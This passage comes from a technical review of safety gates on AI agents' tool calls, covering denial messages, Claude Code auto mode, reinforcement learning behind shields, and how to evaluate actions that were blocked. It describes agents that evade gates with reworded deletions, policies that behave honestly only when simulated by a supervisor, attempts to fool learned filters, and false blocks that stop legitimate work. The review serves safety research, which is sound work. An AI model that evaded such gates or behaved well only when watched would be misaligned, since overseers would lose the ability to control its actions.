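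The gap is large, but it mostly reflects whether the agent got a second chance. Blocking alone rejected the whole request, including its legitimate part, so the comparison doesn't show which of the five fields helped, or whether a bare "try again" would have worked as well. In a separate test with attacks in outside content, allowing three corrections instead of one raised task completion only from 73.2% to 74.9% and nearly doubled the running time. Ying and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures come from the agent's limited ability.

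Giving agents more guidance may also let more attacks succeed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, compared two systems that give agents feedback before they act. ToolSafe gives a generic hint to try safer tools. Their own system explains the problem and tells the agent whether to refuse the task or revise its plan. With the model Kimi-2.5 and malicious instructions planted in tool results, agents completed 10.1% of tasks under ToolSafe and 75.1% under the new system, but the attack success rate also rose from 2.9% to 7.7%. Without either system, the attack success rate was 60.2%. The two systems use different guard models, so these differences can't be attributed to the wording of the feedback alone.

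### The case for generic errors

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, argue for telling the model less about a block. In their system, a model plans a set of tool calls in advance, and separate software checks and runs them. If the gate blocks a call, the model learns only that the step failed and can't tell the block from a broken tool. Their main reason is that detailed denials can disclose the gate's rules, which matters most when someone other than the user may be steering the agent. The gate is ordinary code that compares each call with permissions set outside the model, so it stops a forbidden call whether or not the model cooperates or understands why.

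However, a generic error encourages the agent to treat a block as a failed command. When a step fails in KAIJU, a model can propose the same tool with different parameters, another tool, or no replacement. The gate also checks any replacement, so the model can get around a block only if the gate misses something. But a model that knew it had been blocked could stop or ask.

KAIJU also gives the model no way to ask the user questions during a run, which Guerin and Guerin consider an advantage. In their example, a conventional agent found that a Python package was missing and stopped after 12 seconds to ask whether it could install it. KAIJU found another method and finished in 31.7 seconds. But while another tool can make up for a missing package, it can't make up for a missing permission. Their experiments measure speed and completion and don't compare different denials, so they don't test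 the argument for generic errors.

The two sides are partly describing different situations. In τ-bench and τ²-bench, the agent already has the company's policy in its prompt, so quoting a rule discloses little. An operator that keeps its gate's rules private would reveal more by quoting one. Without quoting the rule, it could still tell the agent that the gate blocked the call, that nothing ran, and whom to ask or what the agent may do next. None of these studies tests such a message by itself. On the present evidence, it is reasonable to explain a block when the agent already knows the policy and, in nearly every case, to tell the agent that its call was blocked.

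Some harnesses take information away from the agent after a block. Ahad and colleagues also tested a version of the AgentWatcher monitor that deletes earlier tool results from the agent's history when it flags a call. On 200 test inputs, it cut attack success from 16% to 0%, but task completion fell from 60% to 28%. Deleting a planted instruction is sensible, but an agent that also loses the directory sizes it has just measured has to start again. These lost results may explain part of the drop in task completion.

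### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is a widely used gate that gives the agent a reason for each block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second Claude model that reviews shell commands, web requests and other calls that could do damage. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations or the tools' results. When it blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to respect the boundary in good faith, look for a safer approach and not work around the block.

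If the gate blocks three calls in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the model and brings in the user. In a non-interactive run, it ends the process instead. The Gemma 4 agent that made 50 blocked calls would have reached this limit after the third.

Auto mode began as an optional preview for Team plan customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new sessions on several plans, including Pro, Max and Team, though users could choose another setting. It remained optional at that point for Enterprise customers and API users. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

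False blocks are rare per call but add up over long sessions. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the gate blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. If false blocks were independent, an agent making 100 harmless calls would have a 33% chance of at least one. It would need about 5,000 such calls to reach the limit of 20 blocks, and three in a row would almost never happen by chance. Three consecutive blocks therefore usually mean that the agent keeps trying to do something the gate forbids or the gate keeps making the same mistake, and a person can help in either case.

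Anthropic says that a false block typically leads to one retry, and that Claude usually finds another way or asks the user. It doesn't report how often each happens. The published examples are encouraging but selected. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The gate blocked this and asked the user what to do next. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May included a denial. An engineer there recalls Claude drifting from the request, then explaining why it had been stopped and checking in. The account doesn't report how many of Gusto's denials were false or how many of the tasks with denials succeeded.

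Asking the user can change the gate's decision, because the reviewing model reads the user's replies. If the user answers that nothing reads from `cache_old` and Claude may delete it, the reviewing model has evidence for the next proposal that it lacked for the first. For some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, the user's approval isn't enough, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

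A human reviewer may not decide carefully. In a study Anthropic reported in August, 1,053 paid testers each saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts, about 5% rejected it. So when repeated blocks return a session to manual approval, the decision passes from the gate to a person, and people caught far fewer dangerous commands under the study's conditions. A user who knows the gate has just stopped the agent three times may look more closely than a tester clicking through routine prompts, but the study didn't test that.

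## Learning from blocked actions in reinforcement learning

In the experiments described so far, a block changed the text in an agent's context but not the model. During training, a block can also change the model's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and that change lasts after the run ends. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent acts and receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that the agent earns more reward.

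When a safety gate intervenes, the action that produced the reward may not be the one the policy chose. What the agent learns then depends on the algorithm and on which of the two actions the training record contains.

### The modified-action model

RL theory usually describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward for each action, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that gives later rewards less weight. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add one component:

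$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

Without a gate, the probability that action $a$ runs in state $s$ is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that the agent's policy $\pi$ chooses it. A gate moves probability from the actions it blocks to whatever runs instead. Langlois and Everitt call a decision process with this kind of change a modified-action Markov decision process. The model also covers supervisors who interrupt an agent and robots with damaged motors.

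Several of the algorithms they study keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they update one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $a$ is the action that ran, $r$ is its reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The algorithms differ in how they calculate $V(s')$, the expected reward from the next state onward.

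### A two-state example

Suppose the agent in the disk-space task starts in a state where it can compress old logs, which earns 3 and ends the task, or inspect `cache_old`, which earns nothing and leads to a second state. There it has four options, each of which ends the task:

- `rm -rf cache_old` earns 10 if it runs.
- A reworded deletion that the gate doesn't recognize earns 9.
- Moving the directory to an archive earns 4.
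- Stopping earns 0.

Rewards are undiscounted and count only freed space, not harm. The gate has a 90% chance of replacing `rm -rf` with stopping. Otherwise, the deletion runs, so the learner gets some data on it.

The three table-based algorithms store each executed action with its result, so they all estimate the value of `rm -rf` at 10 and rank it highest in the second state. Their estimates differ on whether the second state is worth reaching.

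| Algorithm | How it values the second state | Value of inspecting | What the agent learns to do | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The highest estimate there | 10 | Inspect, then propose `rm -rf` | 1 |
| Virtual Sarsa | The estimate for the action the policy chooses | 10 | Inspect, then propose `rm -rf` | 1 |
| Empirical Sarsa | The estimate for the action that runs | 1 | Compress the logs | 3 |
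| Evolution strategies | No table; compares the total reward of whole policies | 9 | Inspect, then use the reworded deletion | 9 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignore the gate and learn the policy that would be best if no actions were blocked, so the agent keeps proposing a deletion that rarely runs. Empirical Sarsa accounts for the gate only at later steps. The agent learns to avoid the state where the gate intervenes, but if it ends up there anyway, it still proposes `rm -rf`. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a policy and keep those that earn more reward, optimize reward with the gate in place. They lead the agent to evade the gate with the reworded command. If that command weren't available, they would lead the agent to archive the directory for a reward of 4, which is probably what the gate's designer wants.

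Langlois and Everitt prove these patterns for the general case, but the proofs for the table-based algorithms require every action to run in every state infinitely often. A gate that blocks every `rm -rf` violates this condition, so the theorems don't cover that command. Its table entry keeps its starting value forever. If that value is 0, the agent learns to avoid the command, but if it is 20, a Q-learning agent keeps proposing it however often the gate blocks it.

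### Tests of the four algorithms

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in a small environment where an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. It can complete either task honestly or exploit a flaw for 1 extra point. The real task is worth 2 points more than the simulated one. If the agent enters the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, and the agent loses 3 points. To ensure exploration, the environment sends the agent to the other task 10% of the time.

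The results were the same in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw in both tasks and kept getting caught, averaging −2.6 points by the environment's rules. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulated task and exploited the flaw there, earning 0.6. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves honestly in simulation and exploits the flaw in the real task, earning 2.7. An honest policy would have earned 1.8.

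Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring agents may be preferable, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward is flawed. This is a good argument for a developer who is watching the training, but a weaker one for deploying such an agent, because an agent that never learned to avoid the blocked action will take it as soon as a gate fails to stop it.

Ignoring modifications isn't always desirable either. In one further test, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. In another, drinking whisky earned a small reward but made many later moves random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did the opposite.

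A designer can change this by putting the action the policy chose in the training record. Q-learning then treats the modification as part of the environment and learns to account for it. In the disk-space example, the estimate for `rm -rf` falls from 10 to 1, and Q-learning switches to the reworded deletion.

### Which action to store

RL researchers call training behind a gate "shielding," and they call substitution by the gate "action replacement." Suppose the policy proposes action $a$ and the gate runs $b$ instead. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes four ways to record this. The same choice arises when a gate only blocks, in which case $b$ means doing nothing.

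The table shows what the agent learns from each record if the gate always archives `cache_old` when the agent proposes to delete it. Archiving still earns 4, and the penalty for an intervention is 2.

| What the learner stores | Estimate for `rm -rf` | Estimate for archiving | False belief it can teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ with $b$'s result | 4 | 4 | Deleting the directory has the same effect as archiving it |
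| $a$ with $b$'s result and a penalty | 2 | 4 | Deleting is worse than archiving, even if the block was false |
| $b$ with its own result | Starting value | 4 | The policy chose to archive |
| Both $a$ with the penalty and $b$ | 2 | 4 | Either of the previous two |

None of these estimates depends on what the deletion would have done, because the designer chose a penalty to replace the missing outcome. The estimates would be the same whether `cache_old` was junk or the company needed it every night.

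Storing $a$ with $b$'s result is accurate while the gate stays in place, because proposing a deletion, as distinct from carrying it out, leads to an archived directory. The record becomes misleading if someone removes the gate, because it gives the learner no reason to prefer archiving to deleting.

A penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid deletions, but only those the gate catches. A reworded deletion that gets through incurs no penalty, so the agent can also learn to evade the gate. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier case in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned action filter.

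Storing the executed action $b$ accurately records how the environment responded, but it can cause problems for on-policy algorithms, which assume that their data come from the current policy. If the gate masks unsafe actions before the policy chooses, the chosen and executed actions are the same, so there is only one action to store.

### Comparisons on control tasks

Krasowski and colleagues compared the four records on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a drone, using five RL setups with ten training runs each. They also tested action projection, in which the gate runs the safe action closest to the proposed one. On the drone task, storing $a$ with a penalty led to the most reward and the fewest interventions, under both replacement and projection. It also outperformed the average of the agents trained without a gate. Storing $b$, alone or together with $a$, helped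 under projection but hurt under replacement, most clearly with PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm. They attribute this difference to replacement changing the action more, which makes $b$ less likely to be an action the policy would have chosen.

Later work by a partly overlapping team explains why a penalty helps. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study "action aliasing," in which a gate replaces many different unsafe actions with the same safe one. Slightly unsafe and very unsafe actions then earn the same reward, which gives no indication of which way to adjust the policy. In one demonstration, 50 updates failed to move the policy into the safe range. A penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed action and the safe one provides that information.

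The benefit of penalties depends on the task and the algorithm. Markgraf and colleagues found that, with one on-policy algorithm, penalties clearly improved performance on the pendulum and drone tasks and slightly improved it on an energy management task. Penalties slightly reduced performance on a navigation task where the best route runs close to obstacles. With another algorithm, large penalties sometimes seriously reduced performance on the pendulum task.

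A distance-based penalty is also hard to apply to tool calls, because there is no obvious distance between `rm -rf cache_old` and `ls`. Krasowski and colleagues note the same problem for discrete actions in general. A developer could use a constant penalty, which improved training in their experiments, but it would be the same for a harmless deletion and a disastrous one.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a gate doesn't reduce performance in the long run if the gate is permissive enough, and its filtered agents matched or beat unconstrained ones. A gate that wrongly blocks many actions may not be permissive enough.

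The result also gives little evidence about how an agent behaves after its gate is removed. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) mentions methods that phase the filter out during training but concentrates on performance with the filter in place. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule, so the task reward didn't teach them safety. An agent whose shield masks every unsafe action also has no experience of those actions to learn from.

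### How far this carries over to language-model agents

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume unlimited practice and a separate table entry for every state and action. A language model rarely sees the same state twice, and training changes parameters it uses in every state. The proofs therefore can't predict what a particular model will learn, but the question of which action gets the credit still applies to language models.

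*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains tool-using agents with GRPO, a method that compares several runs of the same task and reinforces what the model wrote in the better ones. Each run gets one overall reward. The updates apply to the model's own text, including its tool calls, but not to what the tools return. If a gate blocked a call, the call would still be part of the model's text, so it would be reinforced or discouraged along with the rest of that text. This amounts to storing the proposed action. Because GRPO also increases total reward directly, it probably responds to a gate more like evolution strategies than like Q-learning. If so, a model trained this way would tend to learn whatever gets past the gate, whether a permitted alternative or a reworded command.

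A deployed model's parameters usually stay fixed after training. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that, in RL generally, the training process adapts when actions start to have different effects, but a finished policy usually doesn't. Language-model agents are a partial exception because they can read a denial and change course within a run. But if an operator removes the gate, the model receives no denial and may have no sign that its next deletion will be executed.

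No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the obvious experiment of training a language-model agent behind a blocking gate and then testing it without the gate. Much of the current work changes something other than the agent. Sun and colleagues, for instance, trained the guard model and treated the agent as a black box. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) did train the agent inside a safety harness, but that harness consists of a safety prompt and a library of written procedures rather than a blocking gate. On AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests, the method raised the refusal rate of the small model Qwen3.5-4B from 29% to 84%. The method improves the harness and the model together, so this figure doesn't show how much of the gain the model would keep without the harness.

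The closest result on removing a safeguard comes from *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which trained models with a safety guardrail in their context and tested them without it. High reward with the guardrail was a poor guide to behavior without it. The GRPO run earned the highest average training reward, 0.855, compared with 0.793 and 0.784 for two runs that used other methods. Without the guardrail, it showed no improvement on new prompts and did worse than the other two.

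This evidence is limited. GRPO trained on 1,000 prompts and the other methods on 30, so the comparison isn't matched. A run trained without the guardrail can't serve as a control because its published results cover only the first 50 steps, while the main tests used models from step 150. The guardrail was also part of the context the model could read before acting, not a gate.

As a direct test, researchers could train two copies of one model behind the same gate, one with a penalty for blocked calls and one without, and then run both in a sandbox with the gate on, off, and replaced by a different one. If the reasoning from simpler learners holds, the copy trained with a penalty should propose fewer deletions than the other when the gate is off, but it may also have learned more ways to word a deletion so that the original gate misses it.

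## What blocked actions hide from the evaluator

Even if a gate blocks only a small share of an agent's actions, the missing outcomes can leave the evaluator very unsure how much harm the gate prevented.

### A count of 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions over many tasks. The gate blocks 100 of them. The other 900 run, and 9 of those do harm. The evaluator can correctly report that 1% of executed actions were harmful.

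It is tempting to treat that 1% as the rate for the same agent without a gate. Let $h$ be the number of blocked actions that would have done harm. With the proposals held fixed, the ungated rate is

$$\frac{9 + h}{1000}, \qquad 0 \le h \le 100$$

which can be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%. An evaluator who gives 1% has in effect assumed that $h = 1$, so that the gate picked out harmful actions no better than chance.

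If $h$ of the 100 blocked actions were harmful, the share of blocks that were false is $(100 - h)/100$, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. The gate also allowed 9 harmful actions, so its miss rate is $9/(9 + h)$, which could be as low as 8% or as high as 100%. The log therefore fits both a very good gate and a useless one. A log of 100,000 actions in the same proportions would give the same ranges.

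D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a lender that has records of its loan officers' decisions and wants to know how an AI system would have done. The lender doesn't know whether the applicants its officers rejected but the AI would have approved would have repaid. D'Amour calls these cases the "ambiguous set," and the width of such a range is proportional to their share of all cases. An agent without a gate "approves" everything, so its ambiguous set is all 100 blocked actions, a tenth of the proposals, and the range is 10 percentage points wide.

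Where the AI system was stricter than the officers, the lender had repayment data for every such loan. Similarly, an evaluator can use gate logs to work out how many of the 9 harmful actions a stricter gate would have stopped, but not how many more a looser gate would have let through.

### Sampling the blocked actions

Now suppose the evaluator picks 20 of the 100 blocked actions at random, recovers their outcomes in an isolated copy of the environment, and finds that 12 were harmful. The estimated harmful share and its standard error are

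$$\hat{p} = \frac{12}{20} = 0.6, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

| | Before sampling | Best estimate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of blocks | 0–100% | 60% | 39–81% |
| Share of false blocks | 0–100% | 40% | 19–61% |
| Ungated harm rate | 0.9–10.9% | 6.9% | 4.8–9.0% |
| Gate's miss rate | 8–100% | 13% | 10–19% |

Learning the outcomes of 20 blocked actions cuts the range for the ungated rate by more than half, but most of that gain depends on choosing the 20 at random. Without random selection, the evaluator knows only that at least 12 of the blocked actions were harmful and at least 8 were not, which gives a range of 2.1% to 10.1%. An evaluator who picks the easiest blocked actions to replay gets only this wider range, because a deletion inside one folder is much easier to replay than an email to a customer and may also be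 less harmful.

The standard error is slightly too high for these 100 blocks because the sample covers a fifth of them. Correcting for this gives about 0.10. For future runs, the uncorrected error is probably too low, since blocks tend to cluster in a few episodes, as they seem to have done in Yi and Song's rollouts.

Real gates are also hard to evaluate because few dangerous actions are recorded and labeled. Anthropic's 17% miss rate for auto mode on real overeager actions comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. A case entered that set only if Claude attempted something dangerous in a real session and someone noticed and labeled it. Anthropic's later experiment avoided this scarcity by showing paid testers commands already known to be dangerous. That method can measure how many dangerous commands a gate misses, but not how many blocks in ordinary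 use are false.

### What theory says about one-sided feedback

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "selective labels" and proposed a partial remedy called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more defendants than others. Contraction starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known. An algorithm then rejects the riskiest of these until it is as strict as another judge, and the evaluator compares how often each makes a release that turns out badly.

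An evaluator could do much the same by running a lenient gate on some tasks and using the results to assess stricter gates. Unlike a judge, a gate that is ordinary code can be rerun on a logged proposal if the log includes everything the gate read, so the evaluator can see exactly which actions two gates would both block. The outcomes of those actions stay unknown. If every gate blocks `rm -rf`, the evaluator can't use contraction to learn what the command would have done.

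Computer scientists study a similar problem called "apple tasting," in which a learner must taste or discard each apple in a series and finds out whether an apple was rotten only by tasting it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give the example of a spam filter, which gets no correction on the emails it blocks if users never check their spam folder. They calculate how many mistakes the best possible learner must make over $T$ rounds if some rule in a known set is always right. The number either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to $T$ when the learner sees every outcome, but it can also grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ when the learner sees only the outcomes of apples it tastes.

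One of their examples applies to gates. Suppose exactly one type of command is harmless and a gate has to learn which. If it received the outcome of every command, including those it blocked, it would need to make only one mistake. If it receives only the outcomes of commands it allows, it has to allow some that are probably harmful, and its expected mistakes grow with $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of commands, so a hundred times as many commands means about ten times as many mistakes. In the reverse case, where exactly one type is harmful, the gate can allow everything until a command does harm, so it again makes only one mistake. One-sided feedback therefore leads to especially many extra mistakes when a gate has to find rare harmless commands among harmful ones, and these are the commands it is likely to block falsely.

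The theory counts all mistakes equally, so allowing an action that wipes a server counts the same as blocking a harmless one. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) lets the learner choose the order of the items, but the learner still gets no feedback on those it rejects.

### Why reweighting the log does not help

Companies that run recommendation systems often use logs from an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. This is called off-policy evaluation. A standard method, inverse propensity scoring, reweights the logged results:

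$$\hat{R}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a situation, $y_i$ is the action taken in it, $r_i$ is the result, $\pi_0$ is the old policy and $\pi$ is the new one. If the new policy would take an action three times as often as the old one, the result of that action counts three times.

Reweighting fails when the new policy would take actions that the old one never took, because the log has no results for them. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) that the estimate then leaves out exactly the expected result of those actions. In the 1,000-action example, the gated agent is the old policy, the ungated agent is the new one, and harm is the result being measured. If 60 of the blocked actions would have done harm, the true ungated rate is 6.9%, but reweighting gives 0.9% however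 long the log is.

Sachdeva and colleagues study three remedies. Two limit the new policy, either by ruling out actions missing from the log or by keeping it close to the old policy. These can help in choosing a safe policy, but they don't show what would happen without the gate. The third fills the gaps with predicted results, which here would mean predicting the harm of blocked actions from the actions the gate allowed. If the gate works well, the allowed actions are mostly harmless, so they are the wrong examples for learning how harmful the blocked ones would be.

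*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses situations close to the point where the old policy switches from one action to another. If a gate blocks any action with a risk score above 0.8, an evaluator could assume that actions scoring 0.81 are about as harmful as those scoring 0.79, which ran. This assumption is reasonable near the threshold, but it doesn't help with an action that scores 0.99.

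### Ending an episode at its first block

Some harnesses end a run when the gate blocks a call, which makes it harder to measure how long an agent works before it first breaks a rule.

Statisticians have good methods for runs that stop early for an unrelated reason. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how many steps an agent takes before making a particular move, and stops every run at 20 steps. It uses the Kaplan-Meier method, which at each step divides the number of runs that make the move by the number still under observation. *Many Steps into One* (2026) measures how long a system keeps using stored procedures after they go out of date. A simple average counted unfinished cases as if they had ended when the experiment did. Correcting for this made the measured delays 7 to 8 times longer for the study's counter-based rules.

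These methods assume that the runs cut short would have continued much like the others. That assumption holds when runs stop at a fixed limit of 20 steps, but not when a gate ends them because they look dangerous.

Suppose that in 40 of 100 runs, the gate blocks a deletion at step 5 and ends the run. At step 10, 6 of the remaining 60 runs break a rule in a way the gate misses. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share of runs that break a rule by step 10 is 6/60, or 10%. This assumes that 4 of the 40 stopped runs would have done so. If all 40 blocked deletions were real violations, 46% of runs would have broken a rule without the gate, mostly at step 5. If all 40 were false blocks in runs that would have stayed within the rules, the figure would be 6%. Since a working gate mostly stops risky runs, the estimate usually includes too few violations and places them too late.

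If the harness instead lets runs continue after a block, the evaluator still doesn't learn what the blocked action would have done. But the evaluator can measure the time to the first *proposed* violation, because the gate doesn't hide proposals, and can see whether the agent recovers or tries again.

### Why single actions do not add up

The range of 0.9% to 10.9% is calculated with the agent's proposals held fixed, but a block changes what the agent proposes next. The framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues that D'Amour discusses doesn't account for this because it treats cases as independent. The bail comparison doesn't account for it either.

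Suppose the gate blocks `rm -rf cache_old`, and the agent tries two other ways of deleting the same directory, which the gate also blocks. The log has three blocked deletions, but an ungated agent would have deleted the directory once. Such repeats are common. At the rate *LEANGUARD* found after bare denials, 100 blocked calls would represent only about 63 distinct actions.

An evaluator can also underestimate the harm of a blocked action. Without a gate, the deletion might break the nightly job, and the agent might then restore an old backup over newer data. The gated log would not show that second mistake because the agent never had a broken job to fix.

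If the environment is simulated or otherwise isolated, evaluators can run the same tasks with and without the gate instead of adding up single actions. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) did this in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, using a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting larger ones. One version blocked violations, and the other recorded them but let them through. For Llama 3.1, on prompts that required arithmetic, they report an attempt rate of 82% and an execution rate of 41%. They conclude that evaluators who look only at outcomes will underestimate risk.

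The conclusion is sound, but the size of the gap is probably a result of pooling runs with and without the gate. Each version had 50 scenarios of this type, while the paper gives the sample size for these rates as 100. If the agent tried to break the rule equally often with and without the gate, in 41 of 50 runs each, it would have attempted a violation in 82 of 100 runs and executed one in only 41, because half the runs had a gate.

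One of the paper's examples shows why the kind of harm matters as well as the amount. When asked to move $2,000, the agent proposed a single $2,000 transfer in the blocking version and made two $1,000 transfers in the version without it. The two runs differed from the first call onward, so the block can't have caused the difference. But an evaluator who had only the log from the blocking version would have expected a transfer over the limit and missed the splitting.

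Comparing whole runs can also reveal harm that a gate causes. *AgentGuard* (2026) compared 300 guarded runs of a coding agent with an unguarded baseline. Reviewers found that the guard prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs, 29 of which also lost some legitimate work. In another 25 runs, the only effect was lost work. In 7 runs, the agent did something abnormal that it had not done in the baseline. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since two unguarded runs of the same task can also differ.

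### Four evaluators on τ²-bench

With a gate in place, the result can also depend on how the evaluator scores an episode. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 episodes of τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two models from 2025. A second model checked each write, meaning each call that would change the database. The study had four gate conditions:

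| Condition | What happens when the checker rejects a write |
|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing, because there is no checker |
| C1 | The harness records the objection and runs the write |
| C2 | The agent can revise the write up to twice, and then the last draft runs |
| C3 | As in C2, but if the last draft also fails, the gate blocks it and ends the episode |

C1 is valuable to an evaluator because every write that the checker rejects still runs, and its outcome shows whether the rejection was right. This is safe in a simulated database, but not on a live system.

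Im scored every episode in four ways and had two people label 120 of them. One label was whether the agent was right to make or withhold a write. The two people found this kind of error in 53 episodes.

| Evaluator | What it uses | Agreement with people on whether the task was done correctly | Write errors caught (of 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | The final database and the correct answer | 82% | 40 |
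| Model judge | The conversation and tool calls | 58% | 8 |
| Model judge with policy | The same, plus the company's policy | 62% | 9 |
| Boundary check | Whether the task called for a write and whether one happened | 77% | 24 |

The model judge was consistent but lenient. It gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of episodes, but agreed with native scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that failed native scoring.

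In 11 of the labeled episodes, the agent made a write when it should have made none. The model judge passed all 11, and the boundary check caught them all. The boundary check's result is less impressive than it sounds, because Im counted an episode among the 11 only if it contained an unexpected write, which is what the check looks for. The check caught 24 of 53 errors, which is a fairer measure. Of the 29 it missed, 25 were writes that the task called for but that had the wrong content or timing.

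A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes. When it was given the policy, it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that people considered entirely correct.

Without a gate, agents made a forbidden write in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail ones. Im compared C3 with C0 and found no significant effect of the gates for either model or domain after correcting for multiple tests. The strongest trend was toward worse results with the gate, for GPT-4.1 on retail tasks, where 17 episodes passed the boundary check only without the gate and 4 passed only with it.

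Im traced two of the retail failures to a flaw in the gate. The checker saw only the first 800 characters of each message, and in long conversations it saw fewer messages. In one episode, a customer wanted to change a pending order, which the policy allowed. The word "pending" came after the cutoff, so the checker rejected the change five times and the gate ended the episode. In the other, the checker never saw that the customer had proved their identity. After three rejections the agent gave up, and the log recorded a completed episode with no block.

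Both episodes failed native scoring but passed the model judge. The harness kept rejected drafts out of the conversation, so the judge received only a polite exchange. An evaluator relying on that judge would have missed both the false rejections and the damage they did.

### What to report

Using the 1,000-action example, a report on a gated agent should include the following:

| What to report | In the example | Why it matters |
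|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 1,000, with repeats marked | Shows what the agent tried to do |
| Blocks | 100, with the reason for each | Sets the width of the range for ungated harm |
| Executed harm | 9 of 900 | Shows what the gate missed |
| Safe success | Tasks finished without breaking a rule | Plain success can include violations, as in *The Verifier Tax* |
| Denial text | The exact message the agent read | Changes what the agent does next |
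| Results with and without the gate | The same tasks run both ways | Separates the agent from the gate |

The log should also include drafts that the gate rejected and the agent then revised or dropped. Without them, Im's second retail failure would look as if the agent had never tried. If the evaluator can't safely run the tasks without the gate, it can report the range and, where possible, narrow it with a random sample of blocks.

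Without the ungated result, a high score may be weak evidence about the agent. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested agents on projects where they had to carry out each step once and in the right order. A scripted policy that attempted every request scored 0.99 to 1.00 behind the gate. The researchers also built a gate from τ²-bench's airline policy. It raised the success rate of an agent using a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.39 to 0.54, but made no difference to an agent using a smaller model, which rarely broke the policy.

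The comparison also has to use the same tasks. Among real sessions that a safety system had flagged for review, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so they may have chosen auto mode for different work. If the system also flags sessions for attempts that auto mode blocked, the auto mode group will include sessions where no harm occurred, which would lower its rate even if both modes let through the same amount of harm.

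## Dry runs, shadow execution and other ways to recover an outcome

An evaluator who samples blocked actions needs to find out what each one would have done. A tool can preview the action, a harness can run it in a copy of the environment, or a language model can predict the result. A harness can also let the agent continue while holding back the action's effects until someone approves them. These methods differ in how closely they approximate the counterfactual outcome, which is what the action would have caused had it run at the moment it was blocked.

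### Dry runs

A dry run is a tool's own preview of an action's effects. With the `--dry-run` option, for example, the file-copying tool `rsync` compares files as usual but lists the changes it would make instead of making them.

`rm` has no dry-run option, so to preview `rm -rf cache_old` a gate has to run read-only commands in its place. `find cache_old` lists everything the deletion would remove, and `du -sh cache_old` measures the total size. If the directory holds 22 GB, the agent learns that deleting it would free enough space. The preview doesn't show what would happen to the nightly job, because it covers only what `rm` itself would do.

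A preview can also be wrong about the tool's own effects. It may skip a permission check that the real command would fail, and the files may change before the real command runs.

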